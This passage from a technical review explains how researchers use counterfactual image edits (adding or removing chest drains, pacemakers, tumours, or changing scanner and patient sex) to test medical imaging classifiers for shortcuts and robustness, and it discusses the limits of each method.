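| Collapsed lung removed, drain kept (628 images) | Trained to detect only | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| | Trained to detect and outline | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The classifier with 99.1% accuracy still classified 94.5% of the images as COVID-19 after editing removed the signs of the disease. It appeared far better than the comparison classifier on ordinary test images but far worse on the edited ones.

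The comparison classifiers matter because a poor edit could produce the same drop. If the software had left the disease visible or added patches that looked diseased, these classifiers should have failed too, but they mostly did not. The evidence would be stronger if it included the share of these same images that the comparison classifiers called "absent" before the edit. Every edited image is negative, so the last column measures only specificity, while the accuracy on real images covers both sick and healthy patients.

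In the drain test, the comparison classifier still scored 12 points lower on edited images than on real ones. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute this to a mild reliance on drains. Alternatively, some erasures may have left a sliver of air beside the lung, which would make "present" the right answer. Radiologists could decide between these explanations by reading the edited images.

Editing does solve the problem of having too few test cases. Only about 1% of the X-rays in CANDID-PTX show a drain without a collapsed lung, and the real test set has 16 of them. A specificity of 50% measured on 16 cases has a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 72%. On 628 edited cases, the interval runs from 46% to 54%, although it doesn't account for faulty edits.

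The two classifiers that failed were trained on data chosen for its bias. Their results show that the test can detect a severe shortcut, but not how common such shortcuts are in the products hospitals buy.

### Adding abnormalities that hide the lung border

Some programs outline the lungs instead of naming a disease. Developers often train them on healthy chests, where the border is easy to see. Pérez-García and colleagues added three abnormalities to healthy X-rays: pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), a pacemaker, and consolidation, which turns part of a lung white. The edits should not move the lungs, so these are invariance pairs, and the original expert outline is still correct.

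| Added abnormality | Dice score, program trained on mostly healthy chests | Dice score, program trained on varied chests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Oedema | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation | 85.9 | 88.1 |

The researchers conclude that the program trained on healthy chests is less robust, but the difference is smaller than in the other two tests. With a pacemaker or consolidation, the program trained on varied chests lost about two thirds as much as the other and finished only two points ahead. Either these images are hard for both programs, or the edit moved the lung border so that the original outline no longer fits.

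Pérez-García and colleagues suspect that a poor fit explains part of the loss, and they measured how much the choice of editor matters. The program trained on varied chests scored at most 80 on images where LANCE had added oedema, compared with 94 where RadEdit had added it. It scored 86 when RadEdit used an older method of recovering the original image's noise, so the masks alone do not keep the lungs in place. The team could not add an enlarged heart, because it would cover part of the lung and change the correct outline.

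### Removing or adding the companion feature

The reverse test leaves the disease unchanged and edits its companion. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2024), Weng, Pegios and colleagues removed pacemakers and chest drains from X-rays and rulers from photographs of skin lesions. They also added these objects to images that had none.

Their editor uses a separate classifier that recognises the companion feature. At each step, the software estimates the clean image, calculates which changes would move that classifier's score in the desired direction, and adjusts the image accordingly. It also compares the estimate with the original and restores the pixels that differ little, so nobody has to draw a mask by hand.

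To find out whether the test works, Weng and colleagues trained disease classifiers with known degrees of bias. The companion feature appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased training images, and in 0%, 25% or 50% of the others, respectively.

| Disease and companion | Diseased training images with the companion | AUC, test data with the same bias | AUC, balanced test data | Fall in score when removed | Rise in score when added |
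|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Collapsed lung, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Skin cancer, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
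| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

The more biased the training data, the more the edits changed the score. The most biased classifier for collapsed lungs was trained on data where a drain predicted the disease perfectly. Adding a drain raised its score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Perhaps the software left part of the tube visible, or the classifier relied on something else in X-rays of patients with drains. A tester who had only removed drains would have seen little sign of a shortcut.

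The balanced classifiers show how much the editing itself changes the score. Changing the pacemaker moved the balanced heart classifier's score by an average of 0.12, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out across images. At 75% bias, the average movement was only slightly larger, at 0.15. Without the balanced classifier for comparison, a tester might take a movement of 0.12 as evidence of a shortcut.

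The editor may also have learned that pacemakers go with large hearts, and may therefore shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. A classifier that correctly relied on the heart would then give a lower score and appear to depend on the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that edits can change the disease too. To reduce the risk, they trained the classifier that guides the editor only on diseased patients, so that it could not use the disease to recognise a pacemaker. The balanced heart classifier's score barely moved on average when the pacemaker disappeared, so the hearts probably did not shrink much, though a classifier with an AUC of 0.73 might have missed a small change.

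### Adding one finding to a normal X-ray

A model can also use one disease as a shortcut for detecting another, since very sick patients tend to have several. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *RoentMod* by adding single findings to normal X-rays. Their tool adds some noise to the original image, then removes it guided by text such as "right upper lobe mass". It combines two existing public models without further training and uses no masks.

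A radiologist and a radiology resident examined 800 edited X-rays without knowing the prompts and considered 93% realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the edits for six conditions: enlarged heart, oedema, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumonia, hernia and lung mass. Edits for emphysema and lung nodules succeeded less often, and the researchers dropped both.

Cooke and colleagues then ran four publicly available models on the X-rays before and after the edits. Adding one finding generally raised the scores for the others too. They report the changes in percentile points, where a percentile is a score's rank among the model's other scores. When the tool added a lung mass, Ark+'s scores for the other findings rose by 20 to 58 points, even though Ark+ showed the smallest effects overall. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 points. The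 researchers conclude that the models treat any disease as evidence for every other disease.

That conclusion depends on the edits adding only what the prompt requested, and the readers' findings cast doubt on this. They saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the edits for oedema, so an increase in a model's heart score after such an edit is usually correct. They also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edits for each of the other conditions, and oedema in 46% of the edits for an enlarged heart.

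The answer is less clear for the other edits, because Cooke and colleagues report the median change and hearts vary in size. The tool might have enlarged nearly all the hearts a little, with only some crossing the readers' threshold. A sensitive model would then be right to raise most of its heart scores. A large median rise would be suspicious if every heart were either normal or enlarged and fewer than half of the edits enlarged them, because a perfect model's median change would then be zero.

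The rise in hernia scores after an edit for oedema is better evidence of a shortcut, because the two conditions are unrelated and the readers seldom saw unrelated extra findings. But the test compares an edited image with an untouched one, so some of the rise could be a response to editing in general. Running the tool with a prompt for a normal chest would show how much of the rise is due to editing in general.

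The researchers also trained a new classifier on real X-rays from the NIH and edited copies. Adding one finding to an X-ray had much less effect on this classifier's scores for the others. The same tool made the edits for both training and this test, so the classifier might partly have learned patterns specific to its edits. Results on real X-rays are more informative. On NIH test images, the new classifier's AUC was 0.04 to 0.14 higher than that of a public classifier trained on NIH images alone. On three collections from other hospitals, it was 0.01 to 0.22 higher for every condition except lung masses, where it was slightly higher in one collection and slightly lower in two. Some of the gain may come from other differences in how the two classifiers were trained.

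Retraining also introduced a new fault. Each edited copy was meant to have exactly one added finding, and the classifier learned to lower its scores for other findings when one was present. Enlarged hearts in the edited images may have made this worse. If the label for a hernia edit lists only the hernia, up to half of those images train the classifier to ignore a heart that a radiologist would call enlarged.

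### Edits guided by the classifier under audit

The tests so far begin with a suspected shortcut, but an image editor can also search for shortcuts if the audited classifier guides the edits. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* to audit five programs that distinguish melanoma from its look-alikes, including two smartphone apps. For each program, they trained image generators to turn a photograph into two similar versions, one that the program would classify as benign and one as malignant.

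The researchers discarded image pairs that failed to change the program's answer or had obvious flaws. Two dermatologists then looked at thousands of the remaining pairs without knowing which image was which. For each pair, they chose the image they thought more likely to show a melanoma and listed every difference they could see.

The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which differed in most pairs for every program. Dermatologists also use this sign. The images also differed outside the lesion, in skin texture, hair and the overall colour of the picture. For one program, the dermatologists noted a pinker background in one of the two images in 42% of pairs.

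The generators learn what changes a program's answer, so the image pairs they produce are good evidence about the program but may show little about melanoma. To make the program ModelDerm call one real melanoma malignant, the generator lightened the lesion, reddened it and removed hair from the surrounding skin. Dermatologists associate darker pigment with melanoma, so by their standards lightening the lesion should have made it look less malignant. ModelDerm was not trained on close-up images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. On pairs of these images, dermatologists agreed with the program about which one looked malignant less often than chance would predict.

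The two images in a generated pair usually differ in several ways, so DeGrave and colleagues tested one difference, pinkness, separately. They used a formula instead of a generator to make 20,260 skin images pinker or less pink. Making an image pinker lowered the melanoma score from a program called DeepDerm by up to 0.17 and raised the score from the app Scanoma, as expected from the generated pairs. There is no formula for changing most other features, such as an irregular network of pigment, on their own.

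In ordinary photographs, the surrounding skin was often darker in the "malignant" version. The generators cannot distinguish a darker skin tone from dimmer lighting, so it is unclear from the pairs which one affects the programs. If the programs respond to skin tone, they would raise more false alarms in people with dark skin. Responding to lighting might have the same effect, because many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin well.

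How often a difference appears is only a rough guide to its importance, because that frequency also depends on how many photographs have the feature, how easily the generator can change it, and whether a dermatologist can see the change. A feature that never shows up in the pairs may still affect the program.

### Checking the edits

Experts need a long time to check whether thousands of edits worked as intended, so many researchers use another classifier instead. The check becomes circular if that classifier has the same fault that the edits are supposed to reveal. For example, if an image editor is supposed to add a collapsed lung but draws only a chest drain, a classifier that relies on drains will wrongly confirm that the lung has collapsed.

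Gu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained *BiomedJourney*, an image editor, on pairs of X-rays taken of the same patient at different times, with a description of what had changed. They checked its images with three classifiers, for disease, race and age. The disease classifier came from TorchXRayVision, the public library that also supplied two of the four models in RoentMod's stress test. On the disease classifier, BiomedJourney had an AUC of 0.805, barely better than the 0.796 of RoentGen, an older generator that does not use the patient's earlier X-ray.

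Gu and colleagues then ran the same classifier on each patient's real later X-ray and compared its scores with those for the generated images. BiomedJourney's images came much closer to the real scores than RoentGen's did, and they suggest that the usual check had made RoentGen look better than it was. The real later X-ray is a valuable reference, but the comparison still depends on one classifier. If that classifier mistakes drains for collapsed lungs, it will do so in both the real and the generated images.

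In *PRISM* (2025), Kumar, Kriz and colleagues show the danger of guiding an image editor with a biased classifier. In their example, an X-ray of a patient with fluid around the lung, the classifier associated the disease with a medical device. It called the edited image healthy even though the editor had not changed the diseased area. Their own editor follows text prompts rather than a classifier, but they checked its edits with a classifier trained on CheXpert, the dataset the editor was also trained on.

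In the reported tests, removing medical devices with PRISM changed the checking classifier's score by 0.845 on average, compared with 0.781 for an older method. The two figures come from different classifiers, so they don't establish which editor removes devices better. In a more independent test, adding PRISM's images to a classifier's training data raised its accuracy for fluid around the lung from 0.80 to 0.88 on held-out X-rays.

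RadEdit has a milder form of the same problem. It uses a model trained on chest X-rays and reports to discard edits in which the change in the image does not match the change in the text. Pérez-García and colleagues warn that this model may be biased, and that its score does not detect the flaws they found in LANCE and DiffEdit.

Masks make checking easier because they limit where an unwanted change can occur. Cooke and colleagues propose region-specific editing as one way to stop their tool from enlarging hearts, but note that RadEdit is hard to use on a large scale when every image needs a marked region. Masks help least where the disease and its companion overlap, as they often do in an X-ray, which flattens the chest into one image.

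Using human readers avoids the circularity, and those in the RoentMod study found the enlarged hearts that complicate its main result. But Cooke and colleagues note that an edit may also leave traces that a classifier can detect but no human reader can see. Measuring the effect of these traces requires control edits like those of Gurram and colleagues.

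## Changing the scanner or the patient while keeping the disease

A mask can confine an edit to a chest drain or a patch of lung, but it doesn't help with changing the scanner, which affects every pixel, or the patient's sex or age, which affects much of the anatomy. For these changes, researchers use image generators that infer the noise, change a variable and recompute the image, which are the three steps of a counterfactual. The new image should show the same patient as recorded by another scanner, or a similar patient of the other sex. A tester can then check whether a classifier still gives the right answer.

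### Generators built on an assumed graph

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) introduced a structural causal model in which neural networks replace hand-written equations. Researchers first draw a causal graph, then train networks to produce each variable from its causes. For brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the graph contained age, sex, the volumes of the brain and its fluid-filled cavities (the ventricles), and the image. Raising a person's age in the model slightly enlarged the ventricles and shrank the brain, but left the individual pattern of folds in place.

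The graph is an assumption, and a wrong graph gives wrong images. Pawlowski and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits that they had made brighter wherever the strokes were thicker, so they knew how each digit should look after thickening. The average pixel error was 17.6 with the right graph, 31.8 with a graph that lacked the link from thickness to brightness, and 41.6 with one in which the image depended on neither. The same check can't be done on a hospital archive, because it has no correct images to compare with.

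For the image, the model uses an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the image into latent variables, which are numbers that represent the noise, meaning everything about the image that the listed attributes do not explain. The decoder turns the latent variables and the attributes back into an image. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) arranged the latent variables in layers, from coarse to fine, which gave sharper brain scans and chest X-rays. Stammel and colleagues use this layered design for the stress test described below.

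### One mammogram, step by step

Suppose a Selenia Dimensions scanner took a woman's mammogram, and a tester wants to see it as a Senograph 2000D would have recorded it.

1. Abduction: the encoder receives the mammogram and the name of its scanner, and infers the latent variables. These should capture the shape of the breast, the pattern of its tissue and any lesion.
2. Action: the tester replaces "Selenia Dimensions" with "Senograph 2000D" and leaves the latent variables alone.
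3. Prediction: the decoder produces a new image from the same latent variables and the new scanner name.

A decoder tends to lose fine detail, so the method of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also carries over what the decoder failed to predict. For each pixel, the decoder gives an expected value and a typical spread. Suppose it predicts 0.60 with a spread of 0.04 for the Selenia, and the real pixel is 0.62, half a spread above the prediction. If it predicts 0.50 with a spread of 0.06 for the Senograph, the new pixel is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53.

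The graph for mammograms in the Stammel study has a single arrow, from scanner to image. It omits cancer and breast density, so the latent variables have to preserve them. This works only if the scanner is unrelated to everything the graph leaves out. If one scanner is used for sicker patients, the generator cannot separate differences due to the scanner from differences due to the patients, and it may add signs of disease when it changes the scanner. Pawlowski and colleagues list such hidden common causes among the limits of their method. This risk applies to the chest X-rays that Stammel and colleagues used, where about 6.1% of the test images from Philips scanners showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% of those from another manufacturer, IDC.

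### Predicting performance on real images

Stammel and colleagues asked whether edited images can predict how well a classifier will perform on real images from another scanner or from patients of the other recorded sex. They tested pneumonia classifiers on front-view X-rays of adults from PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 images. They also tested classifiers that sort mammograms into four grades of breast density, rather than detect cancer, using images from EMBED, another public collection.

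They trained each X-ray classifier on one group only, for example images from Philips scanners or images of men. Three network designs, three random starting points and two training groups gave 18 classifiers for the scanner experiment and 18 for the sex experiment. A third experiment changed scanner and sex together, so it had four training groups and 36 classifiers. For mammography, they trained nine classifiers on Selenia Dimensions images and tested each on images from three other scanners.

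The researchers then tested each classifier on three kinds of images. The first were edited images, in which the generator had changed the scanner, the sex or both. The second were the original images with a simple change, such as more contrast, more sharpness or some blur. The third were real images from the other group, chosen to match the original test set's proportion of pneumonia in each age band or its mix of density grades. The researchers measured how much each classifier's performance on these images differed from its performance on the originals, and correlated the predicted changes with the real ones.

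| Change | Comparisons | Correlation, edited images | Correlation, best simple change | Edited images predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | Always |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | About 0.47 | 83% |
| X-ray scanner and sex | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | Always |
| Mammography scanner | 27 | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

A correlation can be high even if every prediction is too small, so the researchers also report the average error. When X-ray classifiers moved to Philips images, predictions of the change in average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks true cases above the rest) were off by 0.017 using the edited images and by 0.041 using the best simple change. For the move to IDC images, the errors were almost equal, at 0.032 and 0.031. In mammography, predictions from the edited images underestimated the drop, especially for the Senograph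 2000D. Their average error there was 0.031 in AUC, only slightly below the 0.033 for the best simple change.

### What the match with real images establishes

Realism would be weaker evidence than a comparison with real images from the new machine. An edited mammogram may look real to a radiologist and still lack the difference in contrast or grain that causes a classifier's errors on that machine. The real images are independent of the generator, so a generator that makes realistic but irrelevant changes would fail the comparison.

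The correlation of 0.93 overstates how useful the edited images are for choosing a classifier. The 18 classifiers form two groups of nine. Performance generally rose for those that moved from Philips to IDC and fell for those that moved the other way, and a test that predicted only this difference could reach a high correlation. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of classifiers ranked in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, shows this more clearly. Of the 153 pairs, 81 join classifiers from different groups, so a test that ranked all 81 correctly and the other 72 at random would have a tau of 81/153, or 0.53. The edited images had a tau of 0.49. They seem to have predicted which change of scanner does harm, but there is little sign that they predicted which of two classifiers trained on the same scanner would be harmed more. For recorded sex the tau was 0.70, more than the difference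 between groups could produce alone, so there the edited images did help to rank classifiers within a group.

Stammel and colleagues report no significance tests, because classifiers that share a design, a training procedure and test patients are not independent observations. They also trained each generator on images from all the scanners in the experiment, including the target, so the results do not extend to scanners absent from the generator's training data. Training on the target scanner's images also gave the edited images an advantage over the simple changes, whose strength the researchers set without reference to that scanner. A contrast adjustment fitted to images from the target scanner would have been a stronger baseline.

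The generator did not need pneumonia or density labels, which makes the method practical because a hospital may have many images from a new scanner long before anyone has labelled them. The hospital may not even need many images. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted a generator trained on one X-ray collection to another. The adapted generator could still change a patient's apparent sex when they used only 10% of the new collection's training data.

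Each edited image in these experiments kept the label of the original, on the assumption that the pneumonia was still present and equally visible. In the scanner experiment, each classifier had trained on images from a single scanner, so it could not have learned to treat the scanner as a sign of pneumonia. The drop on Philips images is therefore a failure on unfamiliar images rather than the kind of shortcut that linked a hospital to pneumonia in the audit by Zech and colleagues. The classifiers in the sex experiment had trained on images from both scanners and could have learned to link a scanner to pneumonia, but their test changed only the recorded sex. A tester could check for this shortcut by giving those classifiers images in which only the scanner had changed.

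The real images also came from different patients, matched only on age and pneumonia. Images of the same patient from both scanners would test the generator more directly. For changes in age, Pawlowski and colleagues suggest using a second brain scan of the same person, taken a few years later, as an approximate ground truth.

### Three soundness checks

Without real images for comparison, a researcher can still check whether a generator obeys rules that hold in every causal model. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned three such rules into measurements:

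- Composition: if the tester changes nothing, the image should stay the same.
- Reversibility: if the tester changes the scanner and then changes it back, the original image should return. This applies only where the original noise can be recovered exactly.
- Effectiveness: if the tester asks for a new scanner, the image should look as if it came from that scanner.

No single check is enough. The researchers compared several generators by using each to turn one coloured handwritten digit into another. Two were deliberately useless, one because it always returned the original image and the other because it drew a new digit without using the original.

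| Generator | Difference after changing nothing | Difference after changing the digit and back | Correct digit after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original | 0 | 0 | 10.5% |
| Ignores the original | 19.0 | 19.0 | 97.1% |
| Ordinary encoder and decoder | 6.0 | 7.7 | 98.7% |

Making a generator follow requested edits more reliably can also make it preserve less of the original image. Monteiro and colleagues edited photographs of faces using a hierarchical generator with 42 groups of latent variables. When the generator kept all 42 groups from the original, a null edit changed the face little (a difference of 3.7), but the generator often failed to add or remove a smile. When it kept only eight, it changed the smile more reliably, but the difference under a null edit rose to 20.9.

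Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires a way to recognise the new attribute. Researchers usually train a classifier, here called a detector, to do this, but it may rely on shortcuts of its own. When Monteiro and colleagues trained the digit detector on data in which colour and digit were linked, its accuracy on unbiased images fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the training data to weaken the link raised it to 96.7%. The biased detectors still ranked the generators in almost the same order, so they may be good enough for choosing between generators even where their absolute scores are misleading.

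In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024), hierarchical generators did well on composition, preserving digits, faces and brain scans better than the alternatives, though they smoothed the texture of the brain scans. Smoothing might also hide a faint pneumonia, and a classifier would then be correct to answer "absent" for the edited image. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) partly controls for this by comparing the edited image with a reconstruction instead of the original. The reconstruction has passed through the same networks with no attribute changed. Stammel and colleagues measured their changes from the original images, so their figures include any effect of smoothing.

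A generator that reproduces an image accurately when no change is requested can still alter unrelated features when it makes an edit. Xing and colleagues switched the direction of the X-ray beam, then used a detector to check whether the patient's sex had stayed the same. The detector's prediction matched the recorded sex in 73% of the images from a hierarchical generator and 95% of those from their own. This check covers only attributes for which a detector is available, so if pneumonia faded whenever the scanner changed, a tester would notice only by checking for pneumonia too.

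### Exaggerated attributes

Generators sometimes fail to make the requested change. To prevent this, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues added a second round of training, which adjusts the generator until detectors recognise the requested attributes in the edited images. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues, in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, found that this exaggerates the attributes. They edited chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, and measured how well the detectors recognised race, sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). If the edits are faithful, the detectors' AUC should be about the same as on real images.

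| Images | AUC for race | AUC for sex | AUC for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.938 | 0.996 | 0.942 |
| Race changed, no second round | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.942 |
| Race changed, after second round | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Sex changed, after second round | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Race changed, revised second round | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.943 |
| Sex changed, revised second round | 0.933 | 0.997 | 0.945 |

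After the second round, the detectors recognised race more easily in the edited images than in real ones. Changing a patient's sex also made effusion easier to detect. The training target caused both problems. If a patient has a mild effusion and the detector gives it a probability of 0.65, the second round rewards the generator for pushing that towards 1, even when the tester only wanted to change the patient's race. For every attribute that should stay the same, the revised version uses the detector's original probability as the target, which is 0.65 for the effusion in this example. This nearly removed the unwanted changes, but race was still exaggerated when it was the attribute being changed.

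Both kinds of exaggeration can distort a stress test. If the edit turns mild effusions into obvious ones, a classifier will seem to perform better on the other sex than it does. If the edit exaggerates the changed attribute, the classifier may seem more sensitive to that attribute than it would be with real patients.

Diffusion models have the same problem for a different reason. The weight that strengthens an edit applies to every attribute in its description, including those that should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) shows an edit to breast density that also added circular skin markers to a mammogram. A tester using that image could mistake a diagnostic model's response to the markers for a response to density. The researchers instead give the attributes that should not change a separate weight. In chest X-rays edited to change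 the patient's sex, this reduced the unwanted rise in AUC for other attributes from 0.107 to 0.006.

### When age or sex is evidence about disease

Whether a side effect counts as an error depends on the assumed causal graph. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues assumed that sex, race and effusion are independent, so any change in effusion after an edit to sex was an error. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that age causes effusion, so making a patient older should sometimes add an effusion. In *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging*, Kumar, Pertzov and colleagues (2025) found that a text-guided editor with no causal graph also changed the effusion when they changed the age. This only weakly supports the assumption that age causes effusion, because the editor reproduces associations in the archive, whatever their origin.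 For example, when they asked it only to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed a pacemaker.

A classifier may be right to respond to a patient's age. Suppose a disease affects 2% of 40-year-olds and 10% of 80-year-olds, and that at both ages a faint shadow is nine times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, the shadow raises the probability of disease to about 16% for a 40-year-old and 50% for an 80-year-old. A good classifier should therefore raise its score when an edit makes the patient look older, even if the edit doesn't change the disease or the shadow.

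The example also shows how much the classifier's output should change. The odds of disease before anyone sees the shadow are 2 to 98 in the younger group and 10 to 90 in the older, a ratio of about 5.4, so the classifier's odds should rise by the same factor. A much larger rise would suggest that the classifier gives age too much weight, or that the edit exaggerated the patient's age. If the sign were clear enough to settle the diagnosis, the probability of disease would be close to 100% in both groups, and age should barely change the classifier's answer.

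Age or sex becomes a shortcut when its link with the disease comes from local circumstances, such as which patients a hospital scans or whose illness its doctors tend to miss. A classifier that relies on such a link will make errors where those circumstances differ. Even when the link is stable, a classifier that uses age in place of signs of the disease will miss the disease in young patients. An audit within each age group can reveal this. A doctor who also allows for age when reading the classifier's result counts it twice, even if age is sound evidence, as in the hip-fracture example.

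Sex can also affect a classifier that doesn't use it as evidence of disease. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs on an X-ray, which can make pneumonia harder to see, and a classifier trained only on men has had few examples of this to learn from. Stammel and colleagues therefore interpret their edits as a test of sensitivity to whatever differs between images of men and women in the archive, which may include anatomy, how staff took the images, and shortcuts.

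## Cancer added, removed or simulated in tissue slides and mammograms

Tests that change the scanner or the patient's apparent age are meant to leave the disease unchanged. Other tests change the cancer itself, and what they can prove depends on the kind of image. No tissue sample can confirm whether an edited mammogram should count as showing cancer, but a pathology slide shows the tissue directly. Pathologists diagnose a metastasis, a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body, by finding cancer cells on the slide. If a tester removes every region that contains them, the rest of the slide shows no metastasis by the reference standard's criterion, even though the patient still has one.

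### Adding and removing tumour on tissue slides

A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so most current programs divide it into thousands of small squares, called patches. A foundation model, a large network pretrained on many slides, turns each patch into an embedding. A second network gives each patch a weight, called its attention, and bases its answer on the weighted average of the embeddings. Such a program accepts any number of patches in any order.

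Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024) used this property in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* to build HIPPO, a tool that removes patches from a slide or adds patches from another. HIPPO needs no inpainting, so the altered slide contains only real tissue. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) warn in their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that the older method, covering a region with a solid colour, distorts the result because it gives the network input that isn't tissue.

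The HIPPO team trained metastasis detectors on CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients on which experts have outlined the tumours. The test set has 80 slides without a metastasis and 49 with one, including 27 with only a small deposit, or micrometastasis. To test whether tumour is necessary for a positive result, the researchers removed every patch that overlapped an outlined tumour. To test whether it is sufficient, they ran one experiment that kept only those patches and another that added the tumour from each of the 49 slides to each of the 80 normal ones, which gave 3,920 combinations.

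| Foundation model | Balanced accuracy, original slides | Sensitivity, tumour patches only | Sensitivity, tumour added to normal slides | The same, micrometastases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Virchow2 | 0.959 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Phikon | 0.955 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| REMEDIS | 0.949 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| CTransPath | 0.885 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| RetCCL | 0.769 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

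The first column is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers trained five detectors on each foundation model and kept the one that did best on these same slides.

The UNI detector made no mistakes on the original slides and was the best at finding added tumour. But when the researchers removed the tumour, its specificity was 0.73, so it still classified about 13 of the 49 slides as containing a metastasis. For slides that had contained large metastases, the specificity was 0.59. Removing a margin of tissue around the tumour as well raised the overall specificity to 0.78 with a margin of 64 micrometres and 0.88 with a margin of about a millimetre. The margin made little difference to the other detectors.

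A large tumour may change the tissue around it, and the first removal left that tissue in place. The detector may have been responding to these signs of disease or, as Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also suggest, may have learned an imprecise boundary between tumour and normal tissue. The researchers cut rings of tissue from around the tumours and added them to normal slides. When the rings were about a millimetre wide and began 256 micrometres outside the tumour outline, the UNI detector gave a positive answer for an average of 7 of the 49 tumours, and the Phikon detector for 5. The 256-micrometre gap makes it less likely that an imprecise outline had left cancer cells in the ring. The rings also carried the stain of their original slides, so a good control would be an equal amount of tissue from a distant part of the same slide.

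### Small tumours and misleading attention maps

In another experiment, the researchers added a single tumour patch, 128 micrometres wide, to each normal slide. The Phikon, REMEDIS and RetCCL detectors found it every time. The UNI detector missed it on 33 of the 80 slides, CTransPath on 28 and Virchow2 on 24. The test used only one patch, so the results may not apply to other small tumours. The RetCCL detector never missed this patch but found only 40% of the micrometastases added to normal slides.

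The patch was also added to the 49 slides from which the tumour had been removed. The UNI detector then classified 24 of them as containing a metastasis, up from about 13 before the patch was added. The net gain from the patch was therefore only about 11 slides, a paired discrimination score of about 0.22.

The weighted average helps to explain how a small tumour can go unnoticed. Suppose a slide has 5,000 normal patches, each with a weight of 1 and a score of 0, and a tester adds one tumour patch with a score of 1. That patch needs a weight of 5,000 to bring the average to 0.5. With 16 tumour patches, each would need a weight of only about 313. For most of the detectors, sensitivity stopped rising at about 16 patches, or 0.26 square millimetres of tumour. But when the researchers chose the patches with the least effect, they could sometimes add as much as 1.5 square millimetres of tumour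 without getting a positive result.

Normal tissue can cause misses too. The CTransPath detector missed the metastasis on one slide and gave most of its attention to fat. Removing the fat corrected the answer. Adding this fat to the other slides with a metastasis seldom caused a miss. It reversed 1 of the CTransPath detector's 42 correct answers and 5 of the RetCCL detector's 30.

Developers usually explain such programs with an attention map, which colours each part of the slide by its weight. According to *SCALE* (2026), these maps mainly show where the evidence is concentrated, not which tissue features determine the prediction. They can also highlight regions that do not affect the prediction. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square, imitating a pathologist's marker pen, to every slide without a metastasis and trained a detector on the altered dataset. It reached a balanced accuracy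 of 1.0 and gave high attention to the tumours. Yet removing the tumours did not change its predictions, because it had learned to report a metastasis whenever the blue square was missing.

HIPPO suits only programs that ignore the position of each patch, and the mixtures of tissue it creates may not occur in any patient. The correct answer is also less certain for questions other than metastasis. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* applies HIPPO to programs that predict a score, based on the tumour's genes, for the risk that the cancer will return. The study's hypothesis is therefore that tumour regions are necessary and sufficient for a high score, but this is not true by definition.

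### Changing cells, stain and orientation separately

HIPPO cannot change anything smaller than a patch, such as the shape of a cell's nucleus. In *CPathOGen*, Singhal and Rai (2026) trained a diffusion model to generate small tissue images from separate instructions for the position and type of the cells, the size and shape of their nuclei, and the colour of the stain. The training data were 1.4 million images cut from 1,114 breast cancer slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas. To make a counterfactual pair, the software generates two images from the same random noise, changing one instruction for the second.

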